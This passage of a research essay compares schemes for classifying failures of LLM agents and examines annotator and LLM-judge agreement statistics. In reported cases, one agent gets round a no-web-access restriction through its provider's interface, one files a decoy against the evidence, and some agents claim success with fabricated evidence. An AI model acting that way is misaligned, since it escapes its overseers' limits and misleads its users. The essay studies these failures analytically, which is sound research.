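One of its published cases shows how much difference this makes. A user asked for a shared directory at /srv/shared. The agent tried to create it with sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error saying that sudo was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, built the directory somewhere else and carefully set up the access rules there. It was wrong about permission. Its second command had apparently already created /srv/shared, because the shell would have run the part that failed only after the part that made the directory had succeeded.

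A MAST annotator could reasonably mark this as disobeying the task specification, since the user had named the location. *Failure as a Process* codes it as a false premise. Both labels are accurate, but only the second suggests what to fix. The second label is also much less alarming, because the agent was trying to do what the user asked.

The study's main conclusion is that agents more often misuse available information (epistemic errors, 57.9%) than lack the ability to do the task (competence errors, 32.8%). Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and agent program, at between 44% and 80% of failures. I would put less weight on the contrast between the groups, since using available information is surely part of competence.

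Wang and colleagues label a span as an error if it introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalises a judgment that is mistaken, unsupported, contradicted or premature, and that affects the answer. They don't count failed searches, tentative hypotheses or mistakes the agent recovers from. An agent could therefore spend several spans on an irrelevant topic, return to the question and receive no error label, while a MAST annotator might mark the same run as derailed. The detour would still be visible in the data, because a change of search target or objective is one of the signals for starting a new span.

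The most frequent fault in their data was a gap in the evidence, but runs with this fault were less likely to fail than runs with some rarer faults, such as settling on one candidate too early or misreading a constraint.

A2-Failures defines failure relative to the interests of the agent's principal (the person or organisation it represents) and the rules of the interaction, so an agent can fail by following its instructions. In one security scenario, an agent had a private instruction to conceal which machine an attacker had used. It received proof of the real machine but still filed the decoy. Shekkizhar and colleagues label this "instruction over evidence" and give "disobeying the task specification" as its nearest MAST mode, although the agent followed its private instruction.

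Another of their modes, "environment probing", covers agents that look for a way around a restriction. In one run, no agent was supposed to have web access, but one discovered that its model provider's interface could search the web. It used the interface to find the winner of the 2026 World Cup and passed the answer on, and the team got full marks. The agent never left its task, so a derailment label would have missed the worrying part of the run, which was that the agent got around the restriction.

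### Tool errors and mistaken beliefs

Only one of the 170 AgentRx runs has an invalid tool call as its critical failure. The category covers only calls that the tool explicitly reports as malformed. An agent that gets such a report has a chance to correct the call, so these errors may be common without often being critical.

The results from Jha and colleagues fit that explanation. They found that a substantial fraction of failed tool calls had purely syntactic errors, with malformed arguments or values of the wrong type. About 12% of calls by GPT-OSS-120B repeated an earlier call, and most repetitions across their trajectories retried a failed call without fixing it. These retries use up context and may contribute to a later failure, but a scheme with one label per run will usually record only the later failure.

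Errors are harder to classify when the agent makes a well-formed tool call but is mistaken about where things are. In one AgentRx run, an agent downloaded a paper to one location and then tried to open a file at another that did not exist, under what looks like a placeholder name. The annotators labeled this "invention of new information". In a run from *Failure as a Process*, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a code repository, and the command silently failed. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong directory. The first visible error came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository. "False premise" seems the natural label for this mistake.

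Agents can also be mistaken about their own tools. In another World Cup run, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave web access to just one agent. After its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, the agent told the others that it had no web access. It never tried an ordinary shell command, which worked for a different agent in the same position. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this "undiscovered capability", and MAST has no equivalent.

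Jha and colleagues' third measure, plan abandonment, sounds most like drift. Both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases. Jha and colleagues give three reasons: new evidence had made the remaining steps obsolete, the agent forgot the steps as its context grew, or it decided too early that it had found the cause. Dropping an obsolete step is sensible and the other two are faults, but in all three cases the agent may still be trying to diagnose the incident.

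Their paper also gives a percentage for each MAST mode and describes these as rates across its own trajectories. But the figures match those that Cemri and colleagues published in October 2025. Different agents on different tasks are very unlikely to produce the same profile, so these percentages can't be counted as a replication.

The counts by model do appear to be new. GPT-OSS-120B had 86 instances of step repetition, for example, and Gemini 3 Flash had 36.

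### Forgotten and ignored instructions

"Specification neglect" covers both an agent that ignores a requirement and one that forgets it. The 14.9% therefore combines two of the explanations for the billing edit. They need different remedies, but we can't separate them using the published totals.

AgentRx comes closer to separating them. It counts a step as an adherence failure only if the agent had all the required information at that step, so the category shouldn't apply if compaction had removed the billing restriction. But the other categories fit poorly. "Under-specified user intent" requires that the information be missing from the user's text, which did include the restriction. The closest category may be "invention of new information", whose definition includes removing or omitting relevant information. It would apply to the summary at step 95 rather than the edit at step 140, and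 few readers would guess from its name that an agent had lost an instruction.

Shekkizhar and colleagues go further and leave out lost history altogether. They report that their 20 modes have no counterpart to MAST's loss of conversation history, conversation reset or step repetition. They argue that these failures depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

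This is doubtful, because compaction works on the context of a single agent, and an agent with a private context can lose an instruction from it just as easily. Their own trajectories include agents that kept asking peers for documents after being told these were unavailable, sometimes in endless loops. This looks a lot like step repetition, though they label it "delegation without integration". The modes are more likely missing because the taxonomy was designed to cover failures caused by the separation between agents and to exclude general weaknesses of the models.

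None of their 20 modes has task derailment as its nearest MAST equivalent. They do not comment on this, but the same choice of scope may explain it. The absence does not show that newer agents no longer derail.

Their scheme does add a category for constraints lost between agents, which MAST covers only loosely. "Scope distortion" applies when one agent delegates work to another and a limit, such as a price ceiling or a required approval, goes missing or changes on the way. A related failure occurred in a sales scenario. A coordinating agent obtained a legal record that approved a discount on conditions, including a 7% cap on renewal increases, but never passed it to the agent that maintained the customer database, so the conditions were lost without any agent having to forget them.

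### Causes and later behaviour

The order of events within a run also affects its label. In *Failure as a Process*, the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error occurred at a median of step 7. The agent passed the point after which it never recovered at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at around step 16. Much of what an annotator reads in a failed run therefore happened after the outcome was settled.

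The study sorts this later behaviour into five patterns:

| What the agent mostly did after the point of no recovery | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |

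MAST applies labels to the whole run, so several of these patterns could each get their own label. If an agent makes a false assumption at step 7 and spends the next 20 steps repairing the wrong component, the run might well be labeled "step repetition" and "task derailment", both of which would describe consequences of that assumption.

Fabrication, the most interesting case for AI safety, appeared in 26% of failed runs, but 84% of it began at or after the point of no recovery. It was therefore usually a response to failure rather than the cause, and a fabrication label is weak evidence that the agent had been pursuing some other goal all along. Fabrication is still harmful, because an agent that invents evidence misleads its user.

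Some labels also describe behaviour that is normal in successful runs. Jha and colleagues found step repetition in 59% to 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs, whether they succeeded or failed. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

Disregard for an instruction is especially hard to see from behaviour alone. In a further experiment, *Failure as a Process* gave another model the first part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. Among runs that failed through specification neglect, the model caught 3% when given only the task's name and 22% when also given the core requirements.

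### The billing edit in each scheme

The table below applies each scheme's definitions to the edit at step 140. AgentRx and *Failure as a Process* assign root causes only to failed runs, so we assume that the run failed because a final check rejected any change outside the billing directory. For A2-Failures, we also assume that the developer's agent had delegated the fix to another company's agent.

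| Scheme | Unit labelled | Ignored the restriction | Slid into refactoring | Lost the restriction | Used a wrong path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAST | Whole run, several labels | Disobeying the task specification | Disobeying the specification and task derailment | Disobeying the specification and loss of conversation history | Disobeying the specification, perhaps reasoning-action mismatch |
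| Jha and colleagues | As MAST, plus plans and tool calls | As MAST | As MAST, plus plan abandonment if it dropped its stated plan | As MAST | As MAST; no tool failure, because the call was valid |
| AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues | One critical step per run | Adherence failure | Adherence failure while the goal is still to fix the bug; no clear category after that | Perhaps invention of new information, at the summary | Invention of new information or misinterpretation of tool output |
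| *Failure as a Process* | One decisive error per run | Specification neglect | Specification neglect, or false premise if it assumed the refactoring was wanted | Specification neglect | False premise or output misreading |
| Deep-research scheme, by Wang and colleagues | Each span | Error, probably a missed constraint | Error where the agent commits to the edit; earlier exploration is not an error | Error, probably a missed constraint | Error, unless the agent notices and recovers |
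| A2-Failures, by Shekkizhar and colleagues | Failure modes within a run | Scope distortion | Scope distortion | Scope distortion if the restriction vanished in the handover; otherwise no clear mode | No clear mode |

The slide into refactoring is the closest of the four to goal drift, and only MAST gives it a separate label. AgentRx and *Failure as a Process* would usually group it with ordinary disregard for an instruction. The schemes differ most on the wrong path, which MAST classifies as disobedience, AgentRx as an invented fact, and *Failure as a Process* as a false assumption. A developer who switched from MAST to AgentRx or *Failure as a Process* could see derailment disappear from the failure report even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

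## How far human annotators agree

A failure report can also depend on who labels the trajectories. Two people applying the same MAST definitions to the billing edit might disagree about whether the agent derailed, and so produce different counts. Cemri and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.88 between their annotators, which is very high, but those annotators labelled a handful of trajectories and had helped write the definitions.

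### MAST's agreement study

Three annotators independently labelled the same five trajectories using the current draft of the taxonomy, then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, covering 15 trajectories in all, and their average kappa in the final rounds was 0.88.

Having annotators discuss their disagreements is a good way to write a codebook. When two of them disagree about whether an agent derailed or only broke a constraint, they have found an overlap in the definitions, which they can fix before anyone labels a large set of trajectories. But the annotators also learn things that the codebook doesn't record. By the last round, the three had discussed two batches of borderline cases and could remember how they had settled them, whereas an outsider has only the written definitions.

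In the problem about John's goats and cows, the agent found the right total and then subtracted it from John's $10,000. MAST's definition of derailment leaves open whether one unnecessary subtraction counts as derailment. Annotators who have discussed a similar case will probably agree on the label. A new annotator could reasonably decide that the agent kept its objective and made a reasoning error, for which MAST has no code.

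The agreement score of 0.88 therefore shows that a small group can learn to apply the failure modes consistently. It does not show that a second group, starting from the published definitions, would draw the same boundaries, since two groups could each reach 0.88 internally and still disagree with each other about derailment.

It is also unclear from the released data which version of the taxonomy the 0.88 describes. The data contain 19 trajectories, each labeled separately by three annotators, in four rounds. The list of modes shrank from 18 in the first round to 17 in the second and third and 14 in the fourth. The first three rounds, at five trajectories each, would account for 15 of the 19. If the 0.88 comes from those rounds, the annotators reached it with drafts of 17 or 18 modes, not the published 14. It would then not measure agreement on the final list, though that agreement may be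 just as high, since fewer categories usually make agreement easier.

Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on systems they had not used to build the taxonomy, but they describe its source in two ways. In the introduction they attribute it to their automated annotator, which would make it a measure of how well a language model matches people. In a later section they present it as the result of another round of human annotation. The fourth round in the released data fits the second account, since it seems to be a small extra batch that people labelled with the final 14 modes. If so, 0.79 is arguably the more useful figure, because it measures agreement on the published definitions when applied to unfamiliar systems, though it would be based on about four trajectories.

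The released labels do not allow a meaningful count of derailment or lost history because the codes are not comparable between rounds. Only the last round used the final list, so adding up "2.3" across all 19 trajectories would mix different failure modes.

### Rare labels

Even a clean count would have been small. Suppose two annotators code 100 trajectories for derailment. Each marks it in seven, and they have four of those in common:

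| | Second annotator: derailed | Second annotator: not derailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First annotator: derailed** | 4 | 3 |
| **First annotator: not derailed** | 3 | 90 |

They agree on 94 trajectories out of 100, which sounds excellent. But if their marks were unrelated, they would both mark derailment in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% of trajectories and both leave it unmarked in 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.49%. Chance agreement is therefore 86.98%, and

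kappa = (0.94 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) ≈ 0.54

If the two annotators had each marked derailment in 50 trajectories, their 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. An annotator who never marked derailment would agree with either of them on 93% of trajectories, but the kappa would be 0.

Tang and colleagues avoided kappa because it is sensitive to rare labels. For derailment, though, kappa gives a fairer picture of agreement than the percentage does. When one annotator marks a trajectory as derailed, the other agrees in four cases out of seven, or 57%. A developer who receives a list of seven derailed runs would want to know that a second annotator would have replaced three of them. This disagreement is hard to see in the 94% figure, which mostly reflects the 90 runs in which neither annotator saw a problem.

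The small numbers also make kappa unstable, and a change in one trajectory out of a hundred moves it by about 0.15. Kappa would have been 0.69 if the annotators had agreed on five derailments instead of four, and 0.39 if they had agreed on three.

Fifteen trajectories provide much less evidence about agreement on individual failure types. If derailment occurs in roughly one run in five, as the shares in MAST-Data suggest, the annotators would have seen about three cases across all three rounds. By the same rough estimate, lost history occurs in one run in 13 or 14, so there is about a 30% chance that none of the 15 trajectories contains a case. If no annotator used that label, its kappa would be undefined.

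An average over all the modes does not show how well annotators agree about derailment. For example, two annotators might each make a yes-or-no decision on 14 modes for 15 trajectories, or 210 decisions, and answer yes 40 times. If they agreed on everything except derailment, which each found in three trajectories but never the same ones, their kappa over all 210 decisions would be 0.91. Averaging a separate kappa for each mode would also hide the disagreement, because thirteen modes at 0.95 and one at zero average 0.88. MAST's published average is therefore compatible with both perfect agreement about derailment and none at all.

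### Agreement before discussion

Agreement measured before annotators confer gives a better idea of how an outsider would do. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs by two multi-agent systems and one single-agent coding system. Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience building and debugging multi-agent systems, named the component responsible for each failure and the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Krippendorff's alpha in the first round was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

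The annotators then discussed every case that any of them had marked as uncertain, checked one another's work and continued until they all agreed. Alpha would have been 1 at that point, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows when the researchers measured it.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many traces in the first round were labeled by more than one annotator. They write that the traces were "evenly distributed" among the three annotators, which most naturally means that each trace went to one person. But alpha requires at least two labels for the same trace, so there must have been some overlap.

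TraceElephant's step labels also depend on a rule that an outsider might not guess. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 10, and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it at step 12. TraceElephant places the decisive failure at step 12, because until then the system could still have recovered. An annotator who follows the usual definition of the decisive error step would choose step 10. The two annotations would differ in every case of this kind, even if each rule were applied consistently.

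Some disagreement arises because the logs are incomplete, and no improvement to the codebook would remove it. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs show what each agent wrote but not the input it received. They judged that a developer could not reliably tell who or what was responsible for at least 21% of these failures. The billing case also depends on a missing input, the one the agent received at step 140.

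TraceElephant has no failure categories, so its alphas measure agreement on which component failed and when, but not on the kind of failure. Its alpha of 0.72 for naming the responsible component is still a useful comparison for MAST's 0.88, since identifying which agent went wrong seems no harder than choosing among 14 descriptions of how it went wrong.

### A blind second annotator

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) come closest to testing a taxonomy on an outsider in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They collected 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. They assigned each record one of 65 failure types and noted whether the agent or something outside it was responsible, the stage of work at which the failure arose, and the capability it involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions.

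In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which they attribute largely to ambiguous boundary cases and different readings of the fine-grained labels. They revised the codebook and then froze it. A second annotator practised on a separate set of records before labelling 150 GitHub failures and 80 literature records, without seeing the earlier labels or any model's output. Agreement with the original labels was as follows:

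| Cohen's kappa | GitHub | Literature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the failure | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

These figures are lower than MAST's and probably more informative about what a new team could expect. The second annotator had some training, so the figures reflect a practice session as well as the codebook. The material was also fairly easy to label. A language model had split each GitHub discussion into steps with a single fault, and people had checked the boundaries, so the annotator received a short passage in which the failure was already located. Anyone who labels a whole trajectory has to find the failure first, and two annotators who pick different events will tend to choose different labels.

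Li and colleagues also checked in two ways how many of 50 sampled GitHub episodes MAST could describe. They mapped their 65 types to MAST's 14 modes, which left 33 episodes with no MAST counterpart. When they inspected the episodes individually, they found 39 that MAST could not express. The two methods agreed on 36 episodes (72%), a kappa of only about 0.32. Part of the difficulty in applying MAST to a new kind of failure is therefore deciding whether any of its modes applies.

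### Describing the failure before seeing the taxonomy

A list of categories influences what annotators notice. Someone who has just read the definition of derailment will look for it, and may find it in a run that would otherwise have seemed just clumsy. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) designed the annotation in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* to check for this effect. They studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Human checking was especially important because language models had done most of the work of building the taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates.

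Three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and first described in their own words what had gone wrong, without seeing the taxonomy. The researchers then matched these descriptions to their categories and found a fine-grained label for 93.4% of the errors and a broad one for 98.1%. This is decent evidence that the taxonomy covers what people notice unprompted. It is weaker evidence that the boundaries between categories are natural, because the researchers knew the taxonomy and could choose the best fit for a loosely worded description. The results also don't show whether three people who read the same debate described the same error.

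In the second stage, the annotators saw the taxonomy and assigned every label that applied. Pitre and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of labels that both annotators assigned by the number that at least one assigned. If one annotator marks premature consensus and an ignored correction, and the other marks those two plus answer drift, the score is two out of three, or 0.67. The annotators scored 0.82 on the six broad categories and 0.73 on the fine-grained ones.

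The Jaccard score ignores labels that neither annotator used, so a long list of absent failure modes can't inflate it as it can inflate percent agreement. But very common labels can, because the score doesn't correct for chance. In this corpus, 94.9% of failed debates had a recovery failure, in which the agents failed to correct an error, and 83.4% had a consensus failure. An annotator who marked both without reading the debate would usually be right. If two annotators marked five of the six broad categories at random, each at the rate that Pitre and colleagues report for failed debates, they would score roughly 0.58. The observed 0.82 is well above that, but it is not comparable with a kappa of 0.82, because kappa corrects for chance.

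The scheme itself causes some disagreement, because the same behaviour can belong to different categories depending on its role in the debate. Answer drift, for example, counts as a consensus failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and as a recovery failure if it pulls agents away from a correction they already had. Despite the similar name, it has little to do with goal drift, since the agents keep answering the question they were given.

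### Labels that start from a model's suggestion

All of these figures are based on the assumption that annotators judge separately, which is not true if they all read the same suggestion first. Two annotators who defer to it will agree with each other even if it is wrong, and kappa cannot be used to distinguish this from two people finding the same evidence.

Suppose two annotators have to choose the decisive step in each of a set of 29-step runs, but neither reads the runs properly. Each accepts a model's suggestion 70% of the time and otherwise picks a step at random. They will both accept the suggestion in 49% of runs, and their kappa will be about 0.49, although neither has contributed any judgement.

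In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used model suggestions to help annotators with long runs. They built a benchmark of 486 failed trajectories, 400 from τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer requests, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, where they modify large codebases. The coding runs averaged about 120 steps. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each proposed a critical step for every trajectory. Three annotators then labelled each trajectory while viewing all three proposals and details of why the run had failed.

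Qi and colleagues compared each model's proposals with the final majority labels to check for undue influence. The match ranged from 31.4% for Gemini on SWE-Bench Pro to 76.8% for Gemini on τ²-Bench. They note that no single model consistently determined the outcome. This rules out annotators simply copying one model, but annotators who chose among three suggestions would produce much the same pattern.

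The models matched the labels less often when they worked without the failure details and the annotators had not seen their answers. Under these conditions, GPT-5.4 found the labelled step in only 10.5% of SWE-Bench Pro runs, whereas its earlier proposals had matched the label in 55.8%. Knowing which tests failed must explain some of this difference, and the annotators having seen the proposals may also explain some. Qi and colleagues could have separated the two effects by asking a few annotators to work without the proposals.

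The agreement figure for SWE-Bench Pro excludes the hardest cases. Of the original 110 trajectories, 24 were dropped because no two annotators had chosen the same step. On the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Counting the dropped trajectories as zero agreement lowers the figure to about 52%. Leaving out ambiguous cases is reasonable for a benchmark that needs a correct answer, but it makes the figure a poor guide to how often people agree on an ordinary failed run.

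*Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)*, a documentation page for the annotation tool Potato, provides MAST's 14 failure modes as a ready-made form and cites the kappa of 0.88. Users can have a language model label the trajectories first and then ask people to validate the labels. This saves time and may be the only practical way to label trajectories of 15,000 lines. But confirming a derailment label is easier than noticing the derailment unaided, and the 0.88 is not evidence that labels produced this way are reliable.

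### Agreement on off-task labels

None of these headline figures measures agreement on derailment alone. Cemri and colleagues average over failure modes, Li and colleagues give one figure for each dimension of their scheme, Chen and colleagues cover the component and the step, and Pitre and colleagues distinguish broad from fine labels. Any estimate of how reliably people recognise derailment therefore has to rely on related evidence.

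The most relevant comes from Qi and colleagues. Besides the critical step, their annotators recorded the phase in which the error occurred, such as planning or reasoning, and what the step contradicted. A task conflict contradicts the instructions, a history conflict contradicts something earlier in the trajectory, such as a tool result, and an intra-step conflict contradicts the step itself. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators:

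| Fleiss' kappa | τ²-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical step | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Phase of the error | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| What the step contradicted | 0.41 | 0.38 |

On τ²-Bench, the annotators almost always found the same step but often disagreed about what was wrong with it. The kappa of 0.38 reported for SWE-Bench Pro may be too high. Qi and colleagues report raw agreement of 52.4% there, which allows a kappa of at most 0.29 with three categories, so they probably calculated the two numbers on different sets of labels.

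One of their examples suggests why the distinction is hard. An airline agent kept attempting payments that could not go through. Their diagnostic software labelled its repeated attempts to split a payment, which the booking system doesn't support, as a task conflict, and its repeated attempts to charge the same failed gift card as a history conflict. The agent's behaviour is nearly the same in both cases, and the label depends on the source of the information it ignored.

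Disobeying an instruction (MAST's FM-1.1) and losing track of earlier context (FM-1.4) differ in a similar way, so these low kappas are a reason for caution in counting the two modes separately. The parallel is only partial, because an agent that misreads a tool result also creates a history conflict without having forgotten anything. The billing edit would be a task conflict under all four explanations, so even perfect agreement on this label would not show why the agent made the edit.

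An earlier pilot by the same team shows another difficulty with derailment. Three annotators looked for every error in 50 failed trajectories and had to tie each one to an explicit trigger, such as a violated constraint or a contradicted observation. The researchers rejected vague reasons such as "the agent seems off-track". Even with this rule, kappa for identifying errors was 0.538.

The rule sensibly excludes labels that may rest only on an impression, but it makes gradual derailment harder to label, because no single step may look wrong. If the billing agent slid into refactoring, the first step an annotator could cite is the edit at step 140, which violates the restriction on files. The annotators would record a broken constraint and leave the gradual derailment that led to it unlabelled.

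## Coding by language-model judges

A language model assigned almost all the labels in MAST-Data, so the published share of each failure type depends mostly on how well that model applies the experts' definitions. Cemri and colleagues report that its labels match the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The model could miss many failures and still reach these averages, which don't measure how well it recognises derailment.

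### MAST's automated annotator

The judge is o1, a nearly two-year-old reasoning model from OpenAI. For each trajectory, the software sends o1 a prompt containing the trajectory, the MAST definitions and some worked examples from expert-labelled trajectories. o1 marks which of the 14 modes are present and gives a reason for its labels. This costs $1.80 per trajectory on average, from $0.37 for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus, so labelling all of MAST-Data would have cost roughly $3,000.

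Cemri and colleagues tested the judge on trajectories held out from their human agreement studies, with and without the worked examples:

| | Without examples | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that match the experts | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Precision: share of the judge's labels that the experts also assigned | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Recall: share of the experts' labels that the judge also assigned | 0.62 | 0.77 |
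| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Accuracy is high because most decisions are easy. A typical trajectory has two or three of the 14 failure modes, so the correct answer is "absent" more than four times out of five. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what the judge did. For 100 trajectories, or 1,400 yes-or-no decisions, they imply something like this:

| | Judge: present | Judge: absent |
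| --- | --- | --- |
| **Experts: present** | 168 | 50 |
| **Experts: absent** | 34 | 1,148 |

The judge is right in 1,316 of 1,400 decisions, or 94%, compared with 84% for a judge that never marked a failure. It misses 50 failures, an average of one for every two trajectories, and reports 34 that the experts did not find.

How much these errors affect the labels for a failure mode depends on how common the mode is. Suppose the judge had the same error rates for every mode, missing 23% of real cases and wrongly marking about 3% of the runs without that failure. If 200 runs in 1,000 derailed, it would find 154 of them and add 23 false ones, so about one derailment label in eight would be wrong. If 70 runs in 1,000 lost their history, it would find 54 and add 27 false ones, so a third of those labels would be wrong. The actual error rates surely differ between modes, and derailment is probably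 harder to recognise than step repetition.

The test set is too small to settle this. The agreement studies covered only about 20 trajectories, and the judge was tested on some of them. If it was tested on ten, they would contain about 22 failures spread over 14 modes, with perhaps two derailments.

The worked examples raised kappa by almost 0.2, probably because they reflect some decisions that the annotators reached in discussion but that are missing from the definitions. The kappa of 0.77 therefore measures how well the judge reproduces one small group's labels, and the same model could produce different labels if given another group's examples.

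Cemri and colleagues also had the judge label ChatDev and MetaGPT runs without telling it whether each run had succeeded. The reported percentages are consistent with 60 runs, 22 of them successful. The judge apparently marked derailment in two of the successful runs and two of the 38 failed ones. It marked lost history in two failed runs and no successful ones. Four derailment labels are far too few to show that derailment is harmless, and at the judge's average error rate, one or two of them would be false alarms. But since two of the four were in successful runs, a derailment label from this judge is not enough on its own to show why a run failed.

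### Correlated failure modes

A judge can also find a real problem but give it the wrong label. Cemri and colleagues measured how strongly labels correlate across trajectories, where 0 means two labels are unrelated and 1 means they always appear together. They found only weak correlations, from 0.17 to 0.32, between the three broad categories, and take this as a sign that the categories capture different things. The correlation between individual modes reaches 0.63. The researchers warn that an automated judge may confuse different root causes when modes have similar symptoms.

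A correlation like that can arise in two ways. An agent that loses its history will often repeat steps, so both failures may be present. Or the judge may see one repeated step and mark both modes because both definitions seem to fit. In the billing case, a judge could reasonably mark the single edit at step 140 as disobedience, derailment and lost history. If it did this in every similar run, the three labels would correlate strongly and a developer would seem to have three problems. Asking the judge to quote the passage behind each label would help, because if it always quotes the same passage for two labels, they probably record the same observation.

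A rare label can't correlate strongly with a common one, so low correlations offer only limited reassurance. Suppose lost history occurs in 7% of runs and derailment in 20%, and the judge marks derailment in every run where it marks lost history. The labels would then overlap as much as possible, but their correlation would be only 0.55.

### "The drift" in chat transcripts

The best evidence on how consistently models recognise a loss of focus comes from chat. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the public WildChat collection. They defined eight types of failure that a user may not notice. One of them, "the drift", applies when a conversation "gradually or abruptly loses its connection to the user's original goal". The AI may wander into related topics, add unrequested content,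 or answer its own interpretation of the request.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each labelled the same 10,000 conversations. When they worked directly from the transcripts, their agreement was mediocre. Potts and Sudhof then split the task into two stages:

1. Models tag individual turns with 63 narrower signals, such as "the user corrects the AI" or "the AI contradicts itself".
2. The annotator receives a short report of these tags, including where the tagging models agreed, and assigns the failure types without seeing the conversation.

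This raised agreement on most types, but hardly at all on the drift:

| Cohen's kappa | From transcripts | From signal reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The confidence trap (a wrong answer delivered with certainty) | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| The walkaway (the user leaves with the request unresolved) | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| The silent mismatch (a plausible answer to a different request) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| The drift | 0.28 | 0.32 |
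| All types together | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The two models gave the same answer on the drift in 94% of conversations, but this figure is again high largely because the label is rare. If they used the label equally often, a kappa of 0.32 with 94% agreement means that each marked about 4.6% of conversations but both marked only about 1.6%, so when one model marked drift, the other agreed roughly one time in three.

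The definition probably explains part of this. It covers both slow and sudden changes, and an AI that answers its own interpretation of a request could also count as a silent mismatch. The signals didn't resolve the problem, because the tagging models disagreed about the most relevant one, "off-topic drift" (kappa = 0.42).

The overall kappa of 0.81 measures whether two models draw the same conclusion from the same summary, because in the second stage both models read the same report, which included their own earlier tags. Human annotators likewise agree more when they have all seen the same suggestion. When Potts and Sudhof gave the models the transcript along with the report, kappa fell to 0.68. They chose the reports alone because they wanted to study broad patterns, for which consistency matters most. But there was no human benchmark for the final labels, so the agreement does not show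 that the labels are right.

How much of this applies to agents is debatable. Derailment should be easier to recognise in agents because their task is usually written down at the start, whereas an annotator of a chat often has to guess what the user wanted. But a judge of agents may have to follow one objective through hundreds of steps, while 63% of the sampled conversations had a single user turn. MAST's definition of derailment also covers both a gradual slide and a single bad turn, which seems to be the weakness that matters most here.

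The two-stage method would suit agent trajectories because software can check many of the signals. For the billing case, useful signals would include whether the agent edited a file outside the billing directory, whether the latest summary still contained the restriction, and whether the original bug was already fixed. A label built from such signals is easy to audit, but it can't establish more than the signals do.

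Newer models may also make drift harder to study, because measuring agreement on a rare label takes a very large sample. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the old answers in 2,000 single-turn conversations with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the off-topic signal fell from 74 cases to none.

### The order of the tests

Potts and Sudhof let a conversation have several labels. A judge that must choose one needs a rule for cases where several fit, and that rule can determine the result. Beesetty (2026) found this in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, a study designed to measure something else.

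The study covers 2,316 answers by twelve models to maths word problems in eleven languages. Beesetty was interested in "compositional collapse", where a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. The main alternative was "reasoning drift", where the early steps are correct and a later mistake makes the rest wrong; the term does not refer to an agent's goals. Claude Sonnet 5 read each answer and quoted any evidence it found for each category. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one that had evidence.

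Collapse came out as the most common failure for all twelve models. But 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and reasoning drift together, and the program tested collapse first. When Beesetty tested reasoning drift first and changed nothing else, reasoning drift became the most common failure for eleven of the models. Across all possible orders, collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures.

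The same thing can happen with derailment. Suppose the billing agent wrongly infers at step 90 that the duplicated rounding code is causing the bug. It starts to merge the duplicates, goes on after the bug is fixed, and ends up in the shared library. There is evidence of a reasoning error and evidence of derailment, and both labels are fair. Now suppose a developer has 100 failed runs, and a judge finds the following evidence in them:

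| Evidence in the run | Runs | Label if derailment comes first | Label if reasoning error comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derailment and a reasoning error | 40 | Derailment | Reasoning error |
| Derailment only | 15 | Derailment | Derailment |
| Reasoning error only | 35 | Reasoning error | Reasoning error |
| Neither | 10 | Other | Other |

The report lists 55 derailments and 35 reasoning errors when derailment comes first, but 15 derailments and 75 reasoning errors when reasoning error comes first. Although the runs and the evidence are identical, a reader could conclude from the first report that the agents have trouble staying on task and from the second that they have trouble thinking.

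The same arithmetic applies to any agent study that forces overlapping evidence into one label, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody has measured how often evidence of derailment and evidence of a reasoning error overlap in agent runs. MAST's ordinary labels avoid the problem because a run can have several. However, MAST has no code for a reasoning error, so in this example a MAST report would show derailment in 55 runs and omit most of the reasoning errors. For this pair, its results would be much like those of a scheme that always tests for derailment first.

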